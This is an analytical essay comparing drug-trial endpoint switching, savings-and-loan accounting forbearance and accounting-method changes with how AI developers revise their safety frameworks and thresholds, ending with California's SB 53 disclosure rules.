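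The Board restricted new airlines too much, so the most convincing example of capture is a case of excessive strictness. Evidence of who lost and how the agency used its powers made the example convincing.

By the same standard, the case for capture over the vessel limit is weak. The chance of a crack is a testable measure of the public interest, and the NRC made its limit on that chance stricter. Someone who thinks the public was entitled to keep all of the old margin could still say that policy moved towards the industry. The steam generator tubes make a stronger case for capture, since the NRC accepted that it might miss deep cracks and the industry avoided expensive repairs. To prove capture there, a critic would also need evidence that companies pushed for the change and that their efforts brought it about.

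Officials who deal with an industry every day may also come to share its assumptions, without anyone intending it, and stop noticing other ways to see a problem. Scholars call this cultural capture. It is close to motivated reasoning, but Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if companies deliberately cause it for their own benefit. Failing to prove capture therefore does not show that the regulator was learning.

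An AI developer writes its own framework, so it has no separate regulator to influence. The company always has the motive and always makes the change itself, so the third test is of little use for telling cases apart. The first two tests still apply, but they need a measure of the risk. The NRC had published the highest probability of a crack it would accept, so outsiders could see that it had loosened the limit on steel while tightening the limit on risk. Most AI safety frameworks give no such figure.

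## How do drug trials tell a justified change of endpoint from a biased one?

Researchers sometimes change the main measure of a drug trial after it has begun, and medicine has a fairly clear way to judge such changes. The people who make the change should not have seen the results. They should record the change with a date and a reason, and report the result on the original measure beside the new one. A trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir met these conditions in 2020. Many other trials fail to meet them, usually without their readers knowing. AI developers could easily date and explain their changes and report how a model does under the old rule. Making changes blind would be much harder, because they usually know a model's scores when they revise a threshold.

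### Why researchers choose one endpoint in advance

An endpoint, or outcome, is anything a trial measures to find out whether a treatment works, such as survival after a month or the number of days in hospital. A trial may have more than twenty. Before the trial starts, the researchers name one (occasionally a few) as the primary endpoint. They use it to calculate how many patients they need, and they judge the treatment mainly by it.

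Researchers choose the primary endpoint in advance because a useless drug will sometimes look effective by luck. They usually call a result statistically significant if a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial of a useless drug with one endpoint therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. With five independent endpoints, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A researcher who looks at all five results and then names the best one as primary can publish it as if it were the only test.

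The real increase is usually smaller because endpoints tend to be correlated. Patients who recover sooner also leave hospital sooner, for example, so switching between those two endpoints adds less risk of a false positive than switching between independent ones. Half of the false positives would also be in the wrong direction, making the drug look harmful. But even if we count only those that favor the drug, testing five independent endpoints instead of one raises the chance of a false positive from 2.5% to about 12%.

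If researchers change the endpoint before they know any results, the chance of a false positive stays at 5% however much they want the drug to work, because they can't have picked the new endpoint for its result.

A change of endpoint can be bad even if the team made it without seeing any data. The team could replace survival with a blood test result, for example, and a drug that improved the result but saved nobody would then count as a success.

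### How often do endpoints change, and in which direction?

In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared published trial articles with the trials' protocols, the detailed plans that outsiders rarely see. Danish ethics committees had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. In 51 of the 82 trials that named a primary endpoint (62%), the protocol and the article differed on it. Some researchers had demoted or dropped the original endpoint, and others had promoted a secondary one or added one that was not in the protocol. None of the articles acknowledged a change.

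These switches did not clearly favour significant results. The changes favoured significant results in 16 trials, non-significant results in 14, and some of each in 11. Chan and colleagues could not classify the other 10. They suggest that some switches favouring non-significant results may still have helped the drug, because a significant result can favour the competing treatment. Some protocols were also badly written.

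The same trials did show bias in which outcomes researchers reported in full. Among measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant results as for other results. If researchers fully reported 50% of the other results, for example, they would fully report 71% of the significant ones. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes, 42 of the 49 who replied said no, although the documents showed that all 42 had.

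Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Registration puts the planned endpoints in a public database with a date, so anyone can compare them with those in the published article. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Only 147 had a clear primary endpoint registered before the trial ended. In 46 of these (31%), the published primary endpoint differed from the registered one.

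Mathieu and colleagues could work out the direction of 23 discrepancies, and 19 of them favoured significant results. If each discrepancy were equally likely to favour significant or non-significant results, the chance of 19 or more favouring significant ones would be about 1 in 770. This is much stronger evidence than the same test gave for AI safety frameworks, and the trials are closer to independent observations. However, the direction of another 23 discrepancies is unknown. If all of those favoured non-significant results, the share favouring significant ones would fall from 83% to 41%.

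Later evidence has not settled the question. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of whether switching endpoints favoured significant results. It did in half the trials, but the reviewers thought this figure was probably too low because they often lacked the results for the abandoned endpoints. Outsiders need those results to tell whether a switch favoured a significant result, and researchers who switch silently tend not to publish them.

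A lawsuit provided this information for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug. Consumers and health insurers sued Pfizer for marketing it for unapproved uses such as preventing migraine and treating bipolar disorder. The company's internal documents became available to researchers, who found documents for 20 trials. Pfizer or its own researchers had published 12 of these trials. In eight of the 12, the article's primary endpoint differed from the protocol's. Of the 21 primary endpoints specified in the protocols, the articles omitted six and reported four only as secondary.

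The documents also showed the results for the planned endpoints. When a trial's planned primary endpoint gave no significant result, the researchers either did not report the trial in full or reported it with a different primary endpoint. This pattern would be very unlikely if they had chosen the new endpoints without knowing the results. In ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, Pfizer called the suggestion that it had tried to mislead doctors "untrue" and pointed out that the study grew out of a report written for litigation. The link to litigation is a good reason not to treat gabapentin as typical, since people rarely sue over trials that went well, but it doesn't explain why the endpoints changed when the results were disappointing.

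### Do switched endpoints exaggerate the benefit?

*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined a random sample of trials from all areas of medicine. In 130 of 389 trials (33%), the primary endpoint had changed between registration and publication. Trials with a change reported effects 16% larger on average than trials without one (margin of error 4% to 27%).

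Picking flattering endpoints would produce this difference, but so would replacing an insensitive endpoint with a better one for good reasons. The finding also depends somewhat on which trials are included. When Chen and colleagues left out trials that compared more than two groups of patients, the difference fell to 4%, which could easily be due to chance.

More surprisingly, among the trials whose effects they could compare, 49 of the 132 with public funding had changed their primary endpoint (37%), but only 26 of the 132 with commercial funding had (20%). Chan and colleagues had found a weaker pattern in the opposite direction. Companies may follow their protocols more closely because regulators will examine those protocols, and academics have their own reasons to want a positive result. Either way, a financial stake in the result is a poor predictor of who will change an endpoint.

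Newer studies still find that a quarter or so of trials change their primary endpoint in an important way:

- *In gastroenterology and liver disease,* *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials (27%). The most common one was measuring the endpoint at a different time.
- *In malaria research,* *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that the primary endpoints in 124 of 466 articles (27%) did not match the registry at all. Only four articles gave a specific reason for a mismatch.
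- *At German university hospitals,* *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023) found major changes in 67 of 292 trials (23%) after the trial had started, and changes of any size in 161 (55%).

In 41 of the German trials, the researchers had edited the registry entry so that its latest version matched the article. A reader who compared only those two documents would have found no discrepancy. Registries keep old versions, so anyone who checked the entry's history could still find the change. Meta created the same problem when it replaced its framework without changing the version number.

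### What happened when outsiders complained

Goldacre and colleagues wanted to know whether journals would correct misreported endpoints if someone pointed them out. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial published in five leading medical journals against its original plan. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change an endpoint after a trial begins if they declare and explain the change in the article.

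Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke these rules. That figure includes secondary endpoints, which researchers drop or add far more often than primary ones. Thirteen trials (19%) failed to report a primary endpoint. Researchers also added an average of 5.4 new endpoints per article without declaring them as new. Goldacre and colleagues counted any declared change as correct without judging the reason, so a trial could make a bad change and still pass their check.

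The journals received a correction letter for each of the 58 trials and published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average of 150 days.

Editors of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* made the fair point that planned endpoints can turn out to be wrong, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT already allows for this, and the complaint was about undeclared changes. Other replies were weaker. Editors said they had no space for every planned endpoint, although their articles had room for new ones. The *New England Journal* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that had taken Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial.

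The researchers responded too, and Goldacre and colleagues' companion paper analyses what 20 teams wrote. Some of the recurring arguments were that outsiders should trust the people who ran the trial and that a switch doesn't matter if the main conclusion stays the same. The best defence came from a team that had tested high blood pressure drugs. It said it had listed all the endpoints reported in its article before "data lock and unblinding", meaning before anyone could connect patients' results with the drug they had taken.

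If that is right, the change can't have raised the risk of a false positive. But the team still had to disclose it, because readers can't assess a change they don't know about. Readers would also have struggled to discover this change themselves, since the team had registered conflicting lists of endpoints in different places at about the same time.

The 2025 update of CONSORT still requires researchers to declare and explain important changes, and explicitly extends this to unplanned analyses. It also asks them to state where readers can find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. It does not require researchers to make changes blind, but relies on them to disclose enough for readers to judge whether they did.

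### The remdesivir trial

The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases began testing remdesivir against COVID-19 in February 2020, in a trial called ACTT-1. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug or a placebo. The primary endpoint was each patient's condition on day 15, on a scale from at home with no limitations to death.

The trial's statistician, Lori Dodd, explained in the Office of NIH History's *Behind the Mask* (2022) that the team had borrowed this kind of endpoint from research on flu because nobody knew much about the new disease. Reports from China then showed that COVID-19 lasted much longer than the team had thought, so measuring patients on a single day could miss a real benefit. If a drug shortened an illness from 25 days to 20, treated and untreated patients might look equally ill on day 15. The team switched to measuring how long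 patients took to recover, up to 28 days.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 21 | Enrolment begins, with condition on day 15 as the primary endpoint |
| March 20 | The registry entry changes from a seven-point to an eight-point scale |
| March 22 | Trial statisticians propose time to recovery instead; 72 patients have enrolled |
| April 2 | The team finalizes the change |
| April 19 | Enrolment ends, with 1,063 patients |
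| About April 20 | The public registry shows the new endpoint |
| April 27 | An independent board reviews the results |
| May 22 | The team publishes the results for both endpoints |

Beigel and colleagues (2020) state in the trial's preliminary report that the statisticians who proposed the change did not know which patients were getting remdesivir and had seen no outcome data. Outsiders have to take their word for this, but the circumstances support it. The trial had been running for only 30 days, so almost none of the 72 patients could have completed 28 days of follow-up. The independent board, not the trial team, was responsible for examining the results as they came in, and Dodd recalled being so surprised by the board's findings that she "nearly fainted".

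Patients who took remdesivir recovered in a median of 11 days, compared with 15 for those on placebo. On the original endpoint, their odds of being in a better condition on day 15 were 50% higher, with a margin of error from 18% to 91%. Both results were statistically significant. *Remdesivir in COVID-19* gives the final report's median recovery times as 10 days against 15, and MDedge also reported the 50% improvement on the original measure.

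The switch therefore didn't create the positive result. That alone doesn't make it legitimate, because a biased switch can turn out to be unnecessary. An honest switch can also change the verdict. The main evidence that this one was fair is what the statisticians knew in March and the fact that their reason for switching came from patients in China who had no connection to the trial.

The public registry did not show the new endpoint until about eighteen days after the team had finalized it, when enrolment was already over. This was still a week before the board met, but sceptics would have had less reason for suspicion if the registry had shown the proposal in March.

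KevinMD's *are there reasons to doubt remdesivir* (2020) objected that every endpoint risks missing something and that scientists "can't move the goalposts". Taken literally, that rule would have forced the team to keep an endpoint designed for a shorter illness. The article's better objection was to treating time to recovery as more important than death or the need for a ventilator.

The original scale had separate categories for patients who had died and patients on ventilators. The new endpoint counts both as not recovered, so it discards some of the most important information. The team did report deaths separately, and estimated that 7.1% of patients on remdesivir had died by day 14, compared with 11.9% on placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the switch was unbiased, it may have made the trial's main question less important.

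Changing an endpoint because of outside evidence can still cause statistical problems. Suppose a useless drug happens to do well on the original endpoint, so researchers stop the trial early and then switch to a related endpoint. The drug will probably look better than it should on the new endpoint too. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, calculate how much stricter the final test has to be. In a simulated trial based loosely on ACTT-1, the test statistic for the new endpoint had to reach 2.09, instead of the usual 1.96, for the drug to count as effective. It reached 2.24. ACTT-1 itself didn't need this correction, because nobody had analysed any results before the change.

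### How much of this applies to AI evaluations?

The people running a drug trial can be kept from knowing its results, because each patient gets either the drug or a placebo and someone else can keep the list of who got which. An AI developer has no equivalent list to withhold. It tests a model repeatedly during development, often with the same staff who advise on the rules. Even if it revises a threshold before testing the next model, the last model's scores give it a good idea of what to expect. Anthropic, for example, dated and explained version 2.2 of its policy, but it made the change eight days before it first applied the standard concerned, so it probably wasn't blind to the likely results.

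Deciding on changes without seeing the data would also protect the public less than it does in medicine. When researchers switch endpoints, the drug's result on the new endpoint still has to pass the same 5% significance test. Raising a capability threshold changes the test itself, and a developer can tell without any data that the change makes safeguards less likely to apply. Suppose a developer applies extra safeguards to any model that correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about weapons, and then raises the figure to 70%. A dangerous model that scores 65% would no longer get the extra safeguards, whether or not anyone knew its score when the threshold changed.

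A blind change would offer more protection if the developer was replacing one evaluation with another and had committed to a fixed error rate. For example, it might promise that its evaluations would miss no more than one dangerous model in twenty. If it then replaced a set of written questions with a laboratory study, outsiders could ask whether the study met the same standard. Without such a figure, outsiders can't easily tell a more accurate evaluation from a more lenient one.

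Developers will often have to change rules after seeing the results. Chan and colleagues accept that researchers can be justified in dropping an endpoint if it proves impossible to measure or if new evidence shows that it is unreliable. A developer might similarly discover that the answers to its test questions had leaked into a model's training data. The reason for such a change should be one that would have applied whatever the model had scored. OpenAI's reason for changing how it checks safeguards meets this standard, because the old method was flawed whether a model's results looked good or bad. A complaint about unrealistic questions raised only after a model has crossed a threshold is much less convincing, even if it is correct.

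Disclosure rules are easier to apply to AI, though medicine's experience suggests that people often ignore them. In the five journals that Goldacre and colleagues checked, authors declared only 14% of their new endpoints as new. By Zhu's count, AI developers clearly identified 36% of the changes to their frameworks. These figures measure different things, but they are not evidence that researchers are more candid than AI developers. Registration helps mainly because it preserves the original plan, so outsiders can find changes that authors didn't declare. Old versions of safety frameworks serve the same purpose, but developers often don't publish the scores they treat as passing, as with OpenAI's tests of Astra's safeguards.

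Reporting the original endpoint beside the new one requires no blinding. Whenever a developer changes a threshold, it could similarly publish whether its current model crosses the old threshold and whether it crosses the new one. If the two answers are the same, the change has not yet affected any decision. If the model crosses only the old threshold, readers will know that the developer would have had to do more under its previous rule, and they can judge whether the stated reason for the change is good enough for that model.

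## What do accounting rules show about drifting standards?

Managers and regulators usually know roughly how a new accounting rule will affect reported profits, so they can't make changes without knowing the effect on results, as researchers in a blinded drug trial can. In the 1980s, US regulators lowered the amount of capital that savings and loans had to hold and loosened the rules for measuring it, and hundreds of insolvent ones stayed open. Accounting has two safeguards that work even when everyone knows the figures. A firm that changes its accounting method must also present earlier years' results under the new method, and accountants traditionally require more proof to record a gain than to record a loss.

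### How insolvent lenders met their capital requirements

Savings and loans took short-term deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages earned the same. *Thumbs on the Scale* (Breeden, 1991) reports that their average cost of funds went from 7% in 1978 to just over 11% in 1982, more than their mortgages earned. Breeden, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, cites an estimate that by 1981 the industry owed at least $100 billion more than its assets were worth. The fund that insured its deposits held about $6 billion.

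A lender's capital, or net worth, is its assets minus its debts, and a lender with negative capital is insolvent. The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. Later in 1982, Congress removed the figure from the law and let the regulator set the minimum.

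Two older rules had also become looser without any change in their wording. One let a thrift base its capital requirement on its average deposits over five years, and the other gave a new thrift twenty years to reach the full minimum. These rules suited small local lenders that grew slowly. Once thrifts could attract deposits from the whole country, a new one with $2 million of capital could hold $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year.

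The Bank Board also changed what counted as capital:

| Date | What the Bank Board allowed | Effect on reported capital |
|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | Thrifts could spread a loss on mortgages they had sold over later years | The loss became an asset |
| September 1981 | The insurance fund could buy certificates from troubled thrifts, usually with a promissory note | The certificates counted as capital |
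| July 1982 | Buyers of insolvent thrifts could write off goodwill over 40 years instead of 10 | Buyers reported profits from the purchase |
| Late 1982 | Thrifts could count increases in the value of their buildings | Gains counted, but larger losses on mortgages did not |

To see how the first change worked, suppose a thrift owes its depositors $96 million and holds mortgages with a face value of $100 million. It sells mortgages with a face value of $40 million for only $28 million, because they pay less interest than new loans. The remaining mortgages would also sell at a 30% discount.

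| | Before the sale, ordinary rules | After the sale, ordinary rules | After the sale, Bank Board rules | After the sale, market values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 100 | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| Cash | 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Deferred loss | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Total assets | 100 | 88 | 100 | 70 |
| Deposits owed | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Capital | 4 | −8 | 4 | −26 |

The thrift is insolvent after the sale under ordinary rules, but the Bank Board's rules let it list its $12 million loss as an asset. It therefore reports $4 million of capital, which is above the 3% minimum of $2.88 million. By the end of 1985, thrifts had more than $6.3 billion of such losses on their books, equal to 13% of their reported regulatory capital.

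The Bank Board had a reasonable complaint about the ordinary rules. A thrift that kept its bad mortgages could report them at face value, while one that sold them had to report the loss, so the rules discouraged sales that might have been sensible. But the Bank Board could have solved this by making thrifts recognize losses on the mortgages they kept. The example thrift would then have reported capital of −$26 million both before and after the sale. Instead, the Bank Board hid the loss on the sale, which was the only loss the ordinary rules would have revealed.

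The goodwill rule was even stranger, because a buyer could report a larger profit by buying a worse thrift. Goodwill is the amount by which the price of a business exceeds the value of its identifiable assets minus its debts. In Breeden's example, a buyer takes over a thrift with $3 billion of debts and loans worth only $2 billion, and records the $1 billion difference as goodwill. As borrowers repay the loans in full over about ten years, the buyer books $100 million of income a year. It writes off the goodwill over 40 years, at $25 million a year, so it reports an extra $75 million of annual profit for a decade.

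The Bank Board's explanations for these changes were inconsistent. In 1980 it proposed a rule to match the two periods, warning that a mismatch could distort capital. In August 1981 it withdrew the proposal, saying it would follow generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules for company accounts. The same day, it proposed departing from those principles on mortgage losses. Either decision might have been defensible alone, but together they meant following the standard rules only where they gave a higher figure. Motivated reasoning would produce changing reasons for moves in the same direction, but so would a deliberate policy of keeping thrifts open. The Bank Board was fairly candid about having such a policy. It said it let thrifts count gains on their buildings "to maintain public confidence in the industry".

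### Was keeping them open a reasonable bet?

Many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Thrifts could also keep paying their bills, because most depositors left their interest in their accounts. The government had not provided the money to close the insolvent thrifts. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times what the insurance fund held.

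Early in the crisis, a Cato Institute article accused regulators and industry officials of campaigning to obscure the danger. Congress's auditors at GAO were more favourable. Their report *The FSLIC Insurance Fund* (1983) praised the new ways of helping weak thrifts and said that lowering the capital minimum had usefully relieved pressure to change the accounting rules. It warned against changing those rules just to make an industry look healthier.

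GAO's distinction between the limit and the measurement matters because changing the measurement makes weak firms hard to find. If a regulator only lowers the minimum from 5% to 3%, anyone can still see which firms have 4%. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts were insolvent under the Bank Board's rules, but 695 were insolvent if goodwill and other intangible assets were left out. The Bank Board had also limited its own ability to intervene, because it could not act until a thrift was insolvent under the lenient rules.

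Interest rates fell in 1982, and the industry returned to profit the next year. But of the 222 thrifts that were insolvent under the standard rules in December 1982, GAO found that only 65 had positive capital by September 1986. Another 80 were still insolvent, and 77 had closed, merged or reorganized. The owner of an insolvent thrift had little to lose from risky lending, since the insurance fund would cover most of the losses. According to the FDIC, high-risk property development loans were probably the main cause of failures after 1982. Lenient accounting contributed to those losses by leaving the owners of insolvent thrifts in charge of depositors' money, but Congress had also given thrifts new lending powers, and inspections were weak.

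From 1986 to 1995 the government closed or otherwise resolved 1,043 thrifts. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which the public paid $123.8 billion. Comparing this with the $25 billion estimate exaggerates the cost of delay, because some thrifts that failed later were solvent in 1983 or had not yet opened.

DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, made a fairer comparison. They followed 952 thrifts that were below the capital standard at the end of 1979 and had neither closed nor merged by the end of 1980. Resolving all of them promptly, including those that later recovered, would have cost about $8.4 billion. By July 1992, 361 had closed as independent firms, at a cost equivalent to $20.3 billion in 1980 after adjusting for the time value of money. The $8.4 billion estimate depends on how long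 the mortgages would have lasted, but even the least favourable assumptions put the thrifts' 1979 shortfall at only $13.8 billion.

When the Bank Board tried to tighten the rules again in late 1984, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress fought it. In 1989 Congress required thrifts to stop counting goodwill as capital after a transition period. Some buyers had taken over failing thrifts because regulators had promised that the goodwill would count, and these buyers sued. In *United States v. Winstar Corp. et al* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. A regulator that loosens a rule may therefore have to compensate people who relied on the looser version.

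### Fair-value accounting in the financial crisis

During the 2008 financial crisis, banks asked for relief from fair-value accounting, which requires them to report certain assets at the price they would bring in an orderly sale. Mortgage securities had almost stopped trading, and the few that sold went for very low prices.

The banks' strongest argument was that write-downs could cause more write-downs. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $8 million of capital, and must keep capital of at least 8% of its assets. If the assets lose 2% of their value, the bank has $98 million of assets and $6 million of capital. That much capital can support only $75 million of assets, so the bank has to raise new capital or sell $23 million of assets. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further and force another round of sales. If the first fall was due to panic rather than expected losses,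 solvent banks could fail.

In early October 2008 Congress ordered the SEC to study fair-value accounting rules. The topics, listed by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009), included the rules' effect on that year's bank failures and whether to modify them. On October 10 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, issued guidance on valuing assets in inactive markets. The same month, the European Commission pressed the international standard-setter to let banks move some assets out of fair-value categories.

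In November Robert Denham, who chaired FASB's parent foundation, wrote to President Bush that overturning an accounting standard politically would compromise the credibility of financial reporting, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2009). At a hearing in March 2009, a subcommittee chairman threatened that Congress would act if the standard-setters did not. *Concerns over political influence overshadow FASB's changes to fair value* reports that FASB adopted new rules on April 2, after little more than two weeks of consultation. The rules gave banks more room to replace distressed prices with their own estimates. For many securities that banks didn't intend to sell, only the part of a loss caused by expected defaults now reduced profits.

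The Los Angeles Times' *FASB relaxes accounting rules for banks on assets* reports that the American Bankers Association said the change would make valuations more accurate, while investor groups warned that banks would be too optimistic. Citigroup expected no effect on its accounts. Researchers did not find the predicted rise in income in a sample of banks for the first quarter of 2009.

Later evidence mostly contradicts the claim that fair-value accounting drove the banking crisis. The SEC's study concluded that it had not played a meaningful part in the 2008 bank failures, which the study attributed mainly to credit losses and lost confidence. Brad Badertscher, Jeffrey Burks and Peter Easton (2012) found that fair-value losses had reduced US commercial banks' regulatory capital very little. Banks held most of their loans at cost, and regulators ignored many temporary losses on bonds, so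 falling market prices usually didn't reduce regulatory capital enough to force banks to sell assets.

The evidence from insurers gives the argument more support. Andrew Ellul and colleagues (2015) compared insurers that had to mark downgraded mortgage securities to market with others that could keep them at cost. Those that had to mark to market were more likely to sell the securities. The others kept them and sold other bonds that had gained value, so cost accounting moved some of the selling to another market.

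The relaxation also hid losses, at least in Europe. Peter Fiechter (2011) studied 219 European banks and found that about a third used the new option to reclassify assets. By doing so, these banks avoided substantial losses and reported higher profits and capital. The higher profits don't show whether the banks had misjudged the assets' long-term value. Prices recovered after the spring of 2009, but the Federal Reserve was buying mortgage securities and stress-testing the largest banks at the same time, so we can't tell from the recovery whether the new rules helped.

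### When firms choose their own methods

Companies also choose some of their own accounting methods, so they resemble AI developers more than thrifts did. Amy Sweeney (1994) studied 130 companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which often require a minimum level of profit or capital. As they approached default, they made more accounting changes that raised reported income than similar companies did.

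But Harry DeAngelo, Linda DeAngelo and Douglas Skinner (1994) found little sign of this in 76 large companies with persistent losses and dividend cuts. These companies tended to report lower profits than their cash flows suggested. Most were renegotiating with lenders, unions or others, and a company that wants concessions has reason to look poor. Hundreds of US companies also lowered their reported profits in 1974 by switching to an inventory method called LIFO, which treats the newest goods as sold first. When prices are rising, the newest goods cost the most, so LIFO reduces reported profits and therefore taxes.

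Accounting changes therefore tend to follow the strongest incentive, which doesn't always favour reporting a higher profit. An AI developer has few incentives as direct as a tax bill to make its written rules look stricter than necessary.

Many companies also publish "adjusted" earnings, which leave out costs they consider unusual, such as closing a factory. Companies choose what to exclude, and the exclusions usually raise the reported profit. Yet Nilabhra Bhattacharya and colleagues (2003) examined 1,149 press releases from 1998 to 2000 and found that investors responded more to adjusted earnings than to official operating earnings, and that the adjusted figures were more likely to persist. Jeffrey Doyle, Russell Lundholm and Mark Soliman (2003) found that companies that excluded more costs brought in less cash over the following years, so the costs mattered more than the companies implied.

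Both findings can be right. If a company excludes the costs of a fire that won't happen again and a restructuring that happens every other year, its adjusted figure may predict next year's profit better than the official one and still be too high. Since 2003, US companies have had to show how they get from the official figure to the adjusted one, so readers can deduct any excluded cost they think will recur.

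### Restating earlier years

A company could make a decline look like a recovery by changing an accounting method. If its profits have been falling by $1 million a year, and in the third year it adopts a way of valuing its inventory that adds $2 million to each year's profit, its profits could appear to rise that year.

| Profit, in millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
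| Old method throughout | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| New method from year 3 only | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| New method throughout | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The middle row suggests that the company has turned itself around. The other two show the same steady decline, whichever method is better.

Both main sets of accounting rules therefore normally require the last row. Under the international standard, IAS 8, a company may change its method only if another standard requires it or the new method gives reliable and more relevant information. It must then adjust earlier years as though it had always used the new method, explain the reasons for the change, and show how much each affected line has changed. The US standard, ASC 250, requires a company to justify a voluntary change by showing that the new method is preferable. A listed company must also file a letter from its auditor saying whether the auditor agrees.

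A company that changes its accounting method has to restate earlier results under the new method, whatever its motive. Readers can then see how much of an improvement came from the change in method. If an AI developer changed a safety threshold, restating its earlier evaluations could show readers the same thing. But a company can restate its accounts accurately after choosing a worse method, so readers still have to judge its stated reason for the change.

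The safeguard also has a large gap. When a company changes an estimate rather than a method, it applies the new estimate only from then on, because new information is supposed to change estimates. Spreading the cost of $12 million of computers over six years instead of four, for example, reduces the annual expense from $3 million to $2 million. A company that lengthens its estimate can raise its profits without restating past results, though it normally has to disclose the effect.

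At the start of 2025, Meta and Amazon changed their estimates of how long servers last in opposite directions. Meta lengthened the expected life of some servers to five and a half years, which it estimated would cut that year's costs by about $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly AI. The companies use their equipment differently, so both may have been right. But an outsider who saw only Meta's change would have struggled to tell whether it was based on new evidence or a convenient assumption.

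### Asking for more proof of good news

Accounting conservatism means recording a probable loss early but waiting for firmer evidence before recording a gain. For example, a company that expects to lose a lawsuit usually records the cost before the verdict, while one that expects to win usually waits to record the gain.

Sudipta Basu (1997) worked out how to measure this. Share prices react quickly to good and bad news, so Basu compared each company's earnings with the change in its share price over the same year, using this equation:

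earnings ÷ opening share price = a + b × D + c × R + d × (D × R)

R is the return on the shares, and D is 1 if that return was negative and 0 otherwise. So c measures how strongly earnings reflect good news, and c + d measures how strongly they reflect bad news. If accounting is conservative, d should be positive.

In about 43,000 annual results of US companies from 1963 to 1990, c was 0.059 and d was 0.216. A 10% rise in the share price went with earnings higher by about 0.6% of that price, while a 10% fall went with earnings lower by about 2.8%. Earnings therefore reflected bad news far more strongly than good news in the same year. The good news appeared gradually as the company earned the money.

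Some of this difference may come from the method. Panos Patatoukas and Jacob Thomas (2011) repeated the calculation with the previous year's earnings, which can't reflect later news, and still found an asymmetry. Ray Ball, S.P. Kothari and Valeri Nikolaev (2013) replied that the bias disappears if researchers remove the part of earnings that investors expected.

A conservative company should later report more good surprises than bad ones, because it has already recorded many of its expected losses. A safety framework that began with a precautionary margin could loosen repeatedly for the same reason. Conservative standards are distinguished by how quickly bad news affects them. Anthropic acted conservatively in 2025 when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. The Bank Board did the opposite when it let thrifts count gains on their buildings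 but ignore larger losses on their mortgages.

Managers can also abuse conservatism. A company might expect a lawsuit to cost $6 million but record $10 million in a good year, when few investors will mind. It can reverse the extra $4 million in a later bad year and report it as profit. An AI developer could similarly start with a rule much stricter than it believed necessary, take credit for its caution, and later present each loosening as the result of learning. An outsider could detect this only if the developer had recorded its original estimate of the risk separately from the margin it added.

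## Which procedures allow learning and expose erosion?

California and the European Union require AI developers to explain revisions to their safety frameworks. Neither requires a list of every change or sets a standard for how good the explanation must be, so a developer can obey both and still leave outsiders unable to tell learning from erosion. Environmental and administrative law offer stronger procedures, and Anthropic has adopted a few of its own. All these procedures make honest corrections slower or more awkward, so it matters which changes they apply to.

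### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Under *California Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new text "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". It must also review the framework at least once a year and describe any criteria that trigger updates.

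The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change needs justifying. The deadline also appears to let a developer loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons weeks later. Because the law penalizes developers for violating their frameworks but not for loosening them, a developer that expects to break a commitment has a reason to change it first.

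SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Someone engaged in motivated reasoning believes their own justification, so they could violate this rule only if their statement was unreasonable. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

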